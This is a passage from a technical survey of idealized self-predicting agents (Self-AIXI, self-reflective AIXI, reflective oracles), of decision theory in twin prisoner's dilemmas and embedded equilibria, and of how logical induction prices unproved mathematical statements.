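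Meulemans and colleagues explain why such a simple rule might work well. At first, the agent's actions are one planning step better than those its self-model predicts. The self-model then learns to predict this one-step planning. Choosing the best action given the new predictions amounts to two-step planning, which the self-model also learns. If this continues indefinitely, Self-AIXI's behavior approaches AIXI's.

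Catt and colleagues' argument for convergence had two gaps. One was that they assumed Self-AIXI's own policy is in its policy class, but gave no class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues filled this gap with a reflective oracle. They used the class of policies that programs with access to the oracle can carry out, which contains both a mixture that dominates the class and a Self-AIXI policy based on that mixture.

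The other gap is a technical condition on unusual actions. Roughly, the behavior that the self-model predicts after an unusual action must not be much further from optimal than the behavior it predicts after a typical one. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this condition holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes, apart from some exotic exceptions. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture by showing that, with some universal computers, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never converges to the policy that is best according to its own predictions, even though its hypothesis class contains the truth.

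### What an action causes and what it reveals

An agent that predicts its own actions has to decide whether to treat an action it is considering as evidence about the rest of the world. Under evidential decision theory, the agent updates all its beliefs as if it had learned that it took action a, then calculates its expected reward. Under causal decision theory, it treats the action as an intervention from outside, which can have effects but provides no evidence about how the world already was. The two theories can disagree when the action and some other part of the world have a common cause.

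The program P and its copy are the standard example, known as the twin prisoner's dilemma. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same move as P. With the same payoffs as before (3 or 0 for cooperating, 1 or 5 for defecting), the expected scores are

cooperate: 3p

defect: p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperation is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, or when p is greater than 5/7 (about 0.71). P therefore does better by cooperating even if the other player matches its move only three times in four.

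A causal reasoner instead gives the other player some probability q of cooperating, and q stays the same whatever P does. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting 1 + 4q, so defecting is always better by 1 + q, even if the reasoner learns that the other player is an exact copy.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that the causal calculation is right for an agent that is outside the system it acts on. An embedded agent's deliberation is one of the processes in its world, so nothing intervenes from outside, and the causal calculation discards accurate information by ignoring what the choice reveals. They also prefer evidential reasoning for a practical reason, because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

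A causal decision theorist would reply that P's choice does not change what the copy does. Experience may never settle the dispute, because two copies that always make the same move never see what happens when only one of them defects.

Under a third theory, functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Such an agent cooperates with a copy of itself, but it must reason about what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not give. Nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of these counterfactuals. Meulemans and colleagues get similar behavior from an agent that is uncertain which program it is.

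Self-AIXI is evidential only about itself, in that an action changes its forecast of its own later actions but not its beliefs about the environment. If eating cake today is a sign that it will eat cake tomorrow, it takes that into account, but it would not treat its own cooperation as a sign that a copy will cooperate. According to Wyeth and colleagues, one formula in the original paper leaves out even the update about its own later actions, which would make Self-AIXI a one-step causal reasoner. They think the omission was a mistake.

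### One mixture for the agent and its world

Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI, from July 2025, replaces the two mixtures with a single mixture over whole histories, including actions. It keeps one-step planning, choosing the action with the highest expected future reward given the history and that action. Joint AIXI also predicts actions and percepts together, but its own behavior may be outside its hypothesis class. Self-reflective AIXI uses a reflective oracle, so its hypothesis class contains programs that behave as it does, and the usual convergence theorems apply.

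Meulemans and colleagues independently arrived at a similar idea in November 2025. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", single programs that output the agent's actions and percepts in turn. An action can therefore shift weight between universes and change what the agent expects from everything else in them. The researchers describe the agent as acting as if its choice decided which universe it lives in.

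Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, a single joint mixture and the product of Self-AIXI's two mixtures assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor. Each can therefore learn what the other can, and Wyeth calls the choice between them essentially an inductive bias.

Probabilities that differ only by a constant factor can still lead to different decisions. Suppose a joint mixture gives probability 0.45 to both players cooperating, 0.45 to both defecting, and 0.05 to each of the mixed outcomes. Separate mixtures might give all four outcomes 0.25. No probability differs by more than a factor of five, but p, the probability that the players make the same choice, is 0.9 under the joint mixture and 0.5 under the separate ones. An agent using the joint mixture therefore cooperates, while one using separate mixtures defects. Wyeth's result is reassuring about learning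 over a long life, but it doesn't rule out this difference in a game played once.

Separate beliefs can also lead to cooperation when an agent is wrong about what causes its opponent's move. Meulemans and colleagues give an example in which an agent with an ordinary environment model comes to believe that its opponent's move is a direct copy of its own, made in the same round. The agent predicts the opponent's moves accurately, but it cooperates because it wrongly thinks that cooperating causes the opponent to cooperate.

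### Learning that actions can go wrong

Self-prediction lets an agent learn that it will not always do what it chooses. In the cleaning robot example, AIXI kept returning to the radioactive room because it planned to clean every time. Wyeth's agent forecasts its later actions from its record, which shows that it stops half the time in that room. It therefore values the room at about 0.5 per step, less than the corridor's 0.6, and stays out without a special patch.

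If the agent is already in the room, it still chooses "clean", because it judges each action as if that action will occur. This is the right choice if corruption is occasional random noise. If the radiation takes over completely, every choice is equally good because none has any effect. The method fails if the hardware always swaps two actions, because the agent selects the action it wants and gets the other one. Hardened AIXI could learn to compensate for the swap. Wyeth finds this failure acceptable, since a decision theory is supposed to determine which action the agent wants if it has control.

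Wyeth's argument that the agent learns the correct value of every action also assumes that corruption gives each action at least some fixed positive chance of occurring. Corruption then makes the agent explore without choosing to. Otherwise, the agent might never observe the results of actions it avoids.

### An oracle about a predictor

Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can support their agents, but they also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. It is a mixture of programs that can consult an oracle about the mixture itself. A query names a string h, a bit b and a threshold p, and asks:

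"After h, does the mixture give b a probability greater than p?"

This oracle answers questions by the same rules as a reflective oracle, but the questions can be about only one predictor instead of any program.

The new oracle also treats programs that produce no output differently. A reflective oracle fills in their missing probability, and how it does so influences the mixture in ways unrelated to simplicity. The new mixture leaves that probability out, as Solomonoff's original prior does. However, all agents using one such oracle must share one prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors.

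Before producing each output bit, a program must also work out, without consulting the oracle, the maximum number of queries it will make for that bit. Meulemans and colleagues need this restriction to prove that the oracle exists.

An example suggests why limiting the number of queries helps. Suppose a program repeats one query until the answer is no, and then prints 1. It prints 1 with probability one if the oracle answers yes 99.9% of the time, but never prints anything if the oracle always answers yes. A tiny change in the oracle's probabilities can therefore completely change the program's output, and fixed-point proofs generally can't handle such jumps. A reflective oracle can remove this jump by treating the program as if it printed 1 when it never prints anything, but the new oracle can't do this. If the program can make only ten queries, its output probabilities change smoothly with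 the oracle's.

The limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, which could take infinitely many queries. The agent can still plan a finite number of steps ahead to a chosen precision, because it can calculate in advance how many queries it needs. With two actions and two percepts, for example, there are about a million possible ten-step histories.

The horizon is therefore finite at each move, but it can grow. An agent could look 10 steps ahead now and 20 steps ahead later, with smaller errors. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the horizon grows without limit and the errors shrink to zero, the agents' behavior comes close to optimal by their own predictions. The counterexample for a fixed horizon does not apply to such agents.

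### Why a simplicity prior favors similar agents

Cooperation between copies depends on p, so it matters whether a reasonable prior makes p large. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favors similar agents because a program can use one description for both. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to specify, a universe with two copies may take slightly more than 1,000 bits, while one with two unrelated agents of the same complexity takes about 2,000.

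They measure the effect by comparing the weight of a universe with the weights of its parts. If policy π and environment ν make up a universe, its degree of functional similarity is

S = log₂ [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))]

If π and ν had independent weights, S would be 0. If they each take 1,000 bits to specify separately but 1,050 bits together, S is roughly 950 bits. For every choice of universal computer, Solomonoff's prior provably includes universes with arbitrarily large S. In such universes, the joint mixture's guaranteed upper bound on total prediction loss is lower by exactly S bits. Its actual loss need not be lower in every universe, but on average over the prior it is never higher.

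The comparison between 1,000 and 2,000 bits shows only that a copy is far more likely than one particular stranger. There are a huge number of possible strangers, and together they may be more likely than the copy. The prior does guarantee that the copy hypothesis starts with a share of the probability that depends on how many bits it takes to say "the same agent again", not on how complicated the agent is.

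Evidence can then raise that share. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know they are identical. Each gives some prior probability to the other being a copy and otherwise expects a randomly drawn policy. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so an agent cooperates exactly when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

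Suppose the prior probability of a copy is 0.1. Both agents begin by defecting, and each matching move is evidence that they are the same. If 20% of random policies would have defected three times in a row, the probability of a copy after three rounds is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36

If only 10% of random policies would have defected four times in a row, the probability rises to about 0.53 after the fourth round, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. But if 20% would defect forever, the probability never exceeds 0.36 and the agents never cooperate. So identical agents with the same payoffs may or may not cooperate, depending on their prior.

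### Embedded equilibria

The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player changed its strategy, the others would keep theirs fixed. This assumption may be wrong if the players are copies of each other. Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium, which replaces it with an explicit distribution over how the players' policies might be related. A designer might supply the distribution, for example by training an agent against itself, or it might reflect a natural fact such as kinship. When a player considers a move it would never make, it uses this distribution to work out what the others would do.

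In the earlier game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the distribution might imply that if one player deviated, the other would make the same move with probability p.

- **Mutual cooperation** gives each player 3, and defecting would be worth 5 − 4p. It is an embedded equilibrium if p is at least 1/2.
- **Mutual defection** gives each player 1, and cooperating would be worth 3p. It is an embedded equilibrium if p is at most 1/3.

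The threshold for cooperation is lower than 5/7 because a player in this equilibrium is already certain that the other will cooperate if it does. If p is 0, the other player's move stays fixed and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as in the classical theory.

A correlated equilibrium, in which players receive private signals from a shared device, can't support cooperation here, because a player that ignores its signal has no reason to think the other player will do the same.

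Meulemans and colleagues also define a subjective version of embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. They prove that self-predicting agents with a grain of truth come close to this subjective equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees all the moves. If the agents also share the same mixture, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium.

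The guarantee is much weaker when agents also have to learn the rules and rewards. For any set of deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs under which those policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium. These include dogmatic beliefs like those that can trap AIXI. Self-prediction can make this worse, because an agent can treat its own deviation from its policy as evidence that it was in a bad universe all along.

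### An agent that does not trust its later self

An agent that can foresee its own mistakes may reject a good plan because it expects to carry it out badly. Wyeth describes a problem called "sink or swim", suggested by a researcher who uses the name Diffractor. An agent wants to reach another island and can easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. It would rather stay where it is than drown, so if it predicts that it would sink, it stays.

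Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI would jump, since its plan includes choosing to swim. A one-step planner instead uses its self-model to predict what it would do in the water. If it predicts that it would swim with probability 0.4, jumping is worth only 0.4, so it never jumps and never learns that it would have swum.

Planning one more step ahead solves this version, because the agent then chooses whether to swim instead of predicting it. But suppose the crossing takes ten strokes, and the self-model gives the agent a 90% chance of making each one. A two-step planner chooses the jump and the first stroke, and predicts the other nine. The probability that it makes all nine is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the agent still stays on the shore.

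A horizon that keeps growing eventually covers the whole crossing, but the agent then assumes that it will control every action within the horizon. AIXI goes back into the radioactive room because it makes the same assumption. Meulemans and colleagues' agents with unlimited horizons also have this weakness, because they ignore their self-models when they plan. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

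Wyeth tried to prove that an agent could keep one-step planning if it started with a strong belief in its own competence. Under the proposed theorem, the agent behaves nearly optimally if the environment is deterministic and the agent is nearly certain that the world consists of the true environment plus its own decision rule. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions its policy would not take. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might repair it.

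Suppose the swimmer is 99% sure that it follows its own decision rule and that this rule leads it to stay. The remaining 1% goes to a hypothesis in which it jumps and sinks. When it considers jumping, it has to rule out the 99% hypothesis, in which it stays. Only the hypothesis in which it sinks remains, so jumping looks worthless and the swimmer stays, as it predicted. An equally confident agent whose rule led it to jump and swim would jump, and its prediction would also be correct. An agent's trust in its own rule therefore does not determine which of these rules it has. Logical inductors have a provable form of trust in their later beliefs, but it applies to forecasts, not actions.

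### Actions the agent is sure not to take

The same difficulty underlies a general objection to evidential reasoning. An agent that reads its own source code, or learns to predict itself well, may become certain of what it will do. To evaluate any other action, it then has to condition on something it believes will not happen, and if it assigns that action a probability of exactly zero, the calculation divides by zero.

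Wyeth replies that this can't happen with a universal mixture, because the mixture gives every finite history a nonzero probability. Meulemans and colleagues state this requirement explicitly and call it a grain of uncertainty. A mixture meets it if it includes one universe in which everything happens at random.

This makes the calculation possible, but it does not make the answer sensible. Suppose P is 99.9% sure that both it and its copy will cooperate. Of the remaining 0.1%, nine tenths goes to worlds where a hardware fault makes P defect alone, and one tenth to worlds where both defect. If P defects, it must be in one of these unlikely worlds, so it expects

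0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

That is more than the 3 it expects from cooperating, so P defects, even though it was nearly certain that it would cooperate. If the proportions were reversed, defecting would be worth 1.4 and P would cooperate. The decision depends entirely on how the agent divides the last 0.1% of probability. Wyeth leaves open what happens when learning drives an action's probability very close to zero.

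Meulemans and colleagues handle the limiting case by treating certainty as the limit of less certain beliefs. For the twins, they use beliefs in which both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε gets, one twin defecting still implies that the other defects, so cooperation remains the better choice. This result depends on the sequence of beliefs chosen. Defection would be the better choice under a different sequence with the same limit, in which the small probability goes to one twin defecting alone.

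Random exploration would give the agents real data about unusual actions, but the data might mislead them. If each twin occasionally defects because of independent noise, it will see that the other usually cooperates when this happens. It would then learn that defecting alone gives a reward of 5, and it would lose its evidence for cooperating. Those observations are accurate for accidental defections, but they don't show what P's twin would do if P defected on purpose.

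## How does logical induction put probabilities on unproved statements?

Without an oracle, program P has to judge what its copy will do before it has finished calculating the answer. P could look for a proof. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. But P may have to move before it finds a proof. Levine presents logical induction as a way to have graded confidence in the meantime. P would give "the copy cooperates" a probability and revise it as the calculation went on.

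Suppose someone asks whether a digit of π far beyond any that people have computed is a 7. With nothing else to go on, 10% is a sensible answer. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer because it requires logical omniscience, which means giving probability 1 to every statement that can be proved and 0 to every statement that can be disproved.

The usual argument for coherence is that anyone whose probabilities break the laws of probability can be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the reasoner but together are certain to lose. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats a point that the philosopher Ellery Eells made in 1990: to make a Dutch book, the bookie only needs to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. If a bookie has worked out that the digit is a 4, it can sell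 the reasoner a $1 bet on 7 for 10 cents and keep the money. Only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every such bookie. Logical induction requires the reasoner to be safe only from bookies with limited computing power, and only from losing without limit to a bookie who risks a limited amount.

### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, worked out how much computing power is needed to assign coherent probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic. The answer depends on how strict the requirements on those probabilities are.

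Under a natural condition due to Haim Gaifman, the probability that every number has some property should equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all numbers up to n have it. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves every true statement that a finite calculation can check, so those statements get probability 1. By Gaifman's condition, a true statement about all numbers then also gets probability 1, because its instances do. The same reasoning extends to statements with more layers of "for every" and "there is", so every truth gets probability 1 and every falsehood 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out the arithmetical truths, so no machine can compute these probabilities, whichever of the successively stronger halting oracles it has.

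Mercier and colleagues therefore drop Gaifman's rule and keep two weaker ones. Under the first, every theorem gets probability 1. Under the second, if the axioms prove that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Some limit-computable assignments satisfy both rules. One way to build such an assignment is to go through all sentences in order, accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. Averaging several such assignments, each starting from different observations, gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

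No computable assignment obeys the two rules. If one did, a program could go through the sentences and keep either each sentence or its negation, always choosing so that the sentences kept so far have a positive joint probability. At least one of the two always qualifies, and the program can find one by computing the probabilities more and more precisely. The kept sentences would form a computable list that settles every question of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms, which is impossible by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

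Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable method that still learns logically, and suggest allowing "impossible worlds" that contain contradictions. Logical induction, which is ten years older, fits this description well. Its probabilities are computable and may conflict with one another on any given day, since only their limit has to be coherent.

Logical induction also gives up Gaifman's rule. Some programs never halt, although the axioms can't prove this. For each n, the axioms do prove that such a program hasn't halted within n steps, so each of those sentences ends up with probability 1. The sentence "It never halts" still ends up below 1, because in the limit a logical inductor is certain only of theorems.

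### Prices, traders and exploitation

The definition of logical induction starts from a slow deductive process, which has produced a finite list of theorems by each day. The list for day n might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters, or the theorems in a public database of machine-checked proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their 2016 paper with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with plenty of evidence but no proof. Logical induction concerns what probability such a sentence should have before the deductive process proves or refutes it.

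A market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents works as a probability of 10%.

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy sets how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. When a trader sells a share it doesn't own, it receives the price now and owes $1 if the sentence is true. The trader must produce its strategy for day n within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

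Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings in plausible worlds rather than waiting for every share to pay out. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes all the theorems listed so far true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". It may still contain a contradiction that the deductive process hasn't exposed yet.

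A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose "this digit of π is a 7" costs 60 cents, and so does "this digit of π is not a 7". A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents, whatever the digit is. The criterion permits this mistake on a single day, when the trader makes only 20 cents. If the mistake lasted for 1,000 days, the trader would make $200, and if it lasted forever, the trader would exploit the market.

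Suppose that shares in "the digit in this position is a 7" keep selling at 5 cents, position after position, while one digit in ten is a 7. One share for each of a hundred positions costs $5 in total, and about ten of those shares pay $1 each, so buying gains about 5 cents a share on average.

This second trade carries a risk that the first doesn't, because until someone computes a digit, there is a plausible world in which the share is worthless. A trader with 1,000 unsettled shares would be down $50 in the world where they all fail, and if it kept accumulating shares faster than digits became known, its possible losses would grow without limit. The trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' proof therefore never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Its profits grow slowly but without limit.

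Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but can't prove or refute A or B individually. If a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30, a trader can buy both for 50 cents. Once "A or B" is on the list of theorems, the pair is worth at least $1 in every plausible world.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm first needs a list of all efficient traders. No program can determine in general which programs are efficient, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and cuts the program off on day n once it has used the number of steps the polynomial allows. A program that hasn't produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and no inefficient ones.

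Next, the algorithm caps losses. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's trades whenever they could make it lose more than its budget in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so at least one of its copies has a budget large enough that its trades are never scaled down.

The algorithm then merges all the copies into one trading firm. The copy of trader number k with budget b gets weight 2^−(k+b), and trader k joins on day k, so each day's calculation is finite. The most the firm can ever lose is

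Σ b × 2^−(k+b) = $2, summed over every k and b

Suppose trader 10 could exploit the market with a budget of $5. The firm would receive 1/32,768 of its profits and lose at most $2 on all the other traders combined, so the firm's profits would be unlimited too. The algorithm therefore only has to prevent the firm from exploiting the market.

Finally, the algorithm sets prices. The firm's strategy for day n is a formula that turns prices into trades, and the algorithm uses it to find prices at which those trades gain at most 2^−n dollars in any world. The firm's total gain therefore stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. So the firm doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

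It isn't obvious that such prices exist, since the trades depend on the prices and the prices have to suit the trades. Suppose the firm consists of two traders who deal in one sentence. At price p, the first would buy 0.9 − p shares and the second 0.5 − p, where a negative number means a sale. If the first has three times the weight of the second, the firm's purchases are proportional to

3(0.9 − p) + (0.5 − p) = 3.2 − 4p

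This is zero at p = 0.8, or 80 cents, where the first trader's purchases cancel the second's sales and the firm makes no net trade.

For many sentences at once, the proof uses a rule that adjusts all the prices together. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at current prices, subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged because it is continuous. At those prices, the firm either makes no trade in a given sentence, buys at $1, or sells at $0, since any other trade would make the rule change the price. Nobody profits by buying at $1 or selling at $0. The algorithm tries sets of fractions until it finds one close enough to these prices. It can check each set because the day's trades involve only finitely many sentences.

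Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous rules. Suppose a trader buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one share at 50 cents or more. Its purchases push the price up and its sales push the price down, so no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trade to vary continuously with prices. An acceptable version of this trader buys a full share at 49 cents or less, sells a full share at 51 cents or more, and shifts gradually from buying to selling in between, with no trade at 50 cents. Reflective oracles handle the same kind of jump by giving random answers, whereas logical induction prevents it by restricting the traders. This restriction matters most for sentences about the market's own prices.

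### Prices that settle down and agree

If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents every time. So the price of every sentence must converge.

The limiting prices must also be coherent, by the traditional Dutch book arguments with efficient traders as the bookies. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the theorem was on the list and then buy a share every day, gaining 10 cents on each. Or suppose A and B provably can't both be true, and their prices settle at 40 and 30 cents, but "A or B" settles at 50 cents instead of 70. A trader can buy a share of "A or B", sell a share each of A and B, and keep 20 cents, because the payouts cancel in every plausible world.

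Before the limit, prices can be badly incoherent. The conditional probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. If "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 and B costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12, so the definition caps it at 1. Even so, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus B.

A logical inductor has to assign reasonable probabilities to sentences before their proofs are found. Being right about theorems in the limit is easy, since a program could do it by giving every sentence probability 0 until a proof appeared and 1 from then on.

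### Getting ahead of the proofs

Consider a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this in general. On input 1 it runs for a day, on input 2 for 10 days, on input 3 for 100 days, and so on. Let Sₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each Sₙ can be proved by running the program on input n. S₁₀ takes only a moment to write down, but proving it this way takes a billion days.

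If Sₙ kept costing 90 cents or less on day n, a trader could buy a share, wait for the run to finish, collect $1 and start again. So the price of Sₙ on day n must approach $1 as n grows. The runs can take any length of time, because exploitation is defined without a deadline or interest. The same result holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

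The copy of program P might provide such a sequence. If the copy cooperates in every round, the day-n price of "the copy cooperates in round n" approaches $1 as n grows, even if simulating round n takes far longer than n days.

The market's prices also come to reflect how sentences relate before they reflect which are true. Suppose the three sentences stating that the program outputs 0, 1 and 2 on input n cost 40 cents each. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and owe only $1 once the output is known. The three prices on day n must therefore add up to nearly $1, even if nobody can yet tell which output is right.

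### The digits of π

On day n, an efficient trader has time to compute the nth digit of π, so that digit is too easy an example. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The theorem applies if no efficient method, even one that uses market prices, can pick out a group of these positions in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. The price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" on day n then approaches 10 cents. At 5 cents, the trader who buys one share at a time would make money, and at 15 cents, a trader who sells would make money. If someone later computes the digit, the statement's price moves to $0 or $1.

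The 10% depends on the assumption that these digits of π are hard to predict. If 7s were twice as common in some group of positions that an efficient program could recognize, a trader could bet on 7 only at those positions, and the prices there would have to rise to match. So the market prices the digits as random only to the extent that no efficient trader can predict them better than chance.

### Calibration and its limits

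Suppose only 70% of the sentences priced at about 80 cents are true. A trader who sold one share of each would take in about 80 cents per share and pay out 70 cents on average. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the fraction of true sentences among those priced at about 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%.

The average error in a logical inductor's prices may never settle. "Logical Induction" gives an example in which sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether one hard-to-compute digit of π is even. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but the share of sentences that are true can be far from half. If the first three clusters are false and the fourth is true, 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the fifth is false, the share drops to 9%. No trader can profit from these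 swings without predicting the digits. The theorem for such cases guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero.

The average error does go to zero if an efficient program can determine each case's outcome before the market has to price the next. The groups need soft edges, as in Kusum's result for reflective predictors, here because traders are not allowed to react to a sharp cutoff in price.

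### Learning from observations as well as proofs

In the limit, a logical inductor gives probability 0 only to sentences that the axioms refute. Suppose the price of a sentence they don't refute fell towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but the number of shares it held would grow without limit, and there would always be a plausible world in which every share was worth $1.

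This trader may never be paid, because the sentence might never be proved or disproved. The definition still counts the trader's paper profit as exploitation. This rule is generous, but it stops the market from ruling out sentences without a reason.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this trader to show that logical inductors can also do what Solomonoff's predictor does. They add symbols to the language for a sequence of bits that the axioms do not constrain, such as the output of a webcam. They then prove that the limiting price of "the bits begin with x" is at least a fixed fraction of M(x), Solomonoff's prior for x, which means that the limiting prices dominate M.

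Suppose that for any fraction, however tiny, some string x had a limiting price below that fraction of its prior probability M(x). A trader can approximate M from below and buy strings that cost less than a millionth of M(x). It buys no more than 1,000 shares that could pay out on the same sequence of bits. M gives all sequences together a probability of at most 1, so these shares cost at most a tenth of a cent in total. In some plausible world they are worth $1,000. The trader then looks for strings priced below a trillionth of M(x), buys up to a million shares for at most a millionth of a dollar, and continues in the same way. Its total outlay stays below a cent, and its possible winnings have no limit.

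M does not dominate the limiting prices in return. The limiting prices give a positive total probability to bit sequences that settle every question of arithmetic consistently with the axioms, and M gives these sequences zero probability. If M gave them positive probability, a universal computer fed with coin flips would sometimes print one, which Garrabrant and colleagues note is impossible. This argument doesn't apply to the limiting prices because a program can approximate them in the limit but not from below.

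### What the algorithm still idealizes

An ordinary computer could in principle run the algorithm without an oracle. But on day n it may have to run n traders, and its list includes traders with every polynomial time limit. Its running time therefore grows faster than any polynomial, even without counting the search for prices. Soares's bounded predictor had a similar problem because it took longer to run than the time limit on the programs it simulated.

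The more serious idealization concerns when the guarantees take effect. No logical inductor for such axioms has a computable bound on how long its prices take to become accurate. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any ε, a day after which the price must be above 1 − ε if the sentence is a theorem. One could then test any sentence by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for an ε and a day after the computed one when the price is 1 − ε or less. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so only the second succeeds. The program could therefore be used to decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible for these axioms.

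The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor.

Mercier and colleagues share Sterkenburg's doubts about limit-computability and consider limit-computable probabilities useless in practice. Statisticians also rely on results about very large samples, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve. The objection clearly applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor. It is weaker against the daily prices, which a program can compute exactly and which must fit each new pattern long before the proofs are found. But if P must act today, the criterion alone gives it no reason to trust today's price.

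The algorithm gives a slightly stronger guarantee than the criterion, because it puts a specific limit on each trader's winnings. The firm always gains less than $1, and its other members together never lose more than $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never win more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 10 with a budget of $5, that is $98,304. If this were the trader who buys Sₙ at 90 cents or less, it could profit from at most 983,040 such mistakes. This limit resembles the bound on a Bayesian mixture's total loss, but differs in a major way because the trader holds only one share at a time. While the trader waits a billion days for S₁₀ to pay out, the market can misprice every new sentence in the sequence without losing anything to it.

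## What can a logical inductor know about itself, and can it decide?

A logical inductor's prices come from a program, so some of the sentences it prices are about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that it learns to price these sentences well, and that it comes to trust its later prices. Using the prices to choose actions is much harder, because an agent that predicts itself well gets little evidence about actions it doesn't take.

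### Knowing today's prices

Suppose an efficient program writes one sentence for each day. Consider the claim that on day n, that day's sentence costs between 60 and 80 cents. As n grows, the claim's price approaches $1 on days when the claim is true and $0 on days when it is false. Otherwise traders could profit. For example, if the sentence cost 70 cents and the claim cost only 40, a trader could buy the claim and collect $1 once the deductive process had worked out that day's prices.

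The guarantee leaves out a thin band around each boundary. If the band extends one cent on either side, the guarantee covers prices from 61 to 79 cents and prices below 59 or above 81, but the inductor may be unsure whether a price of 60.2 cents is above 60. The band can shrink towards zero as the days pass, but it never disappears, because traders have to respond continuously to prices and so can't change their trades abruptly between 59.9999 and 60.0001 cents.

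### A sentence about its own price

Let L be the sentence "The price of L today is below 50 cents." Arithmetic contains one such sentence for each day. If L costs 30 cents, L is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 70 cents. If L costs 70 cents, L is false, and a trader who sells a share gains 70 cents. Traders could repeat these trades every day, so the price of L has to approach 50 cents.

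At exactly 50 cents L is false, so selling still looks profitable. But a trader who sells a share at 50 cents must also sell nearly a full share at 49.9999 cents, where L is true and the sale loses about 50 cents. If the price were exactly 50 cents every day, this trader would win every day and exploit the market. The price must therefore fall slightly below that on many days, in a pattern that no efficient trader can use. The fraction of days on which L is true keeps returning close to one half. With a threshold of 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents and the fraction keeps returning close to 80%.

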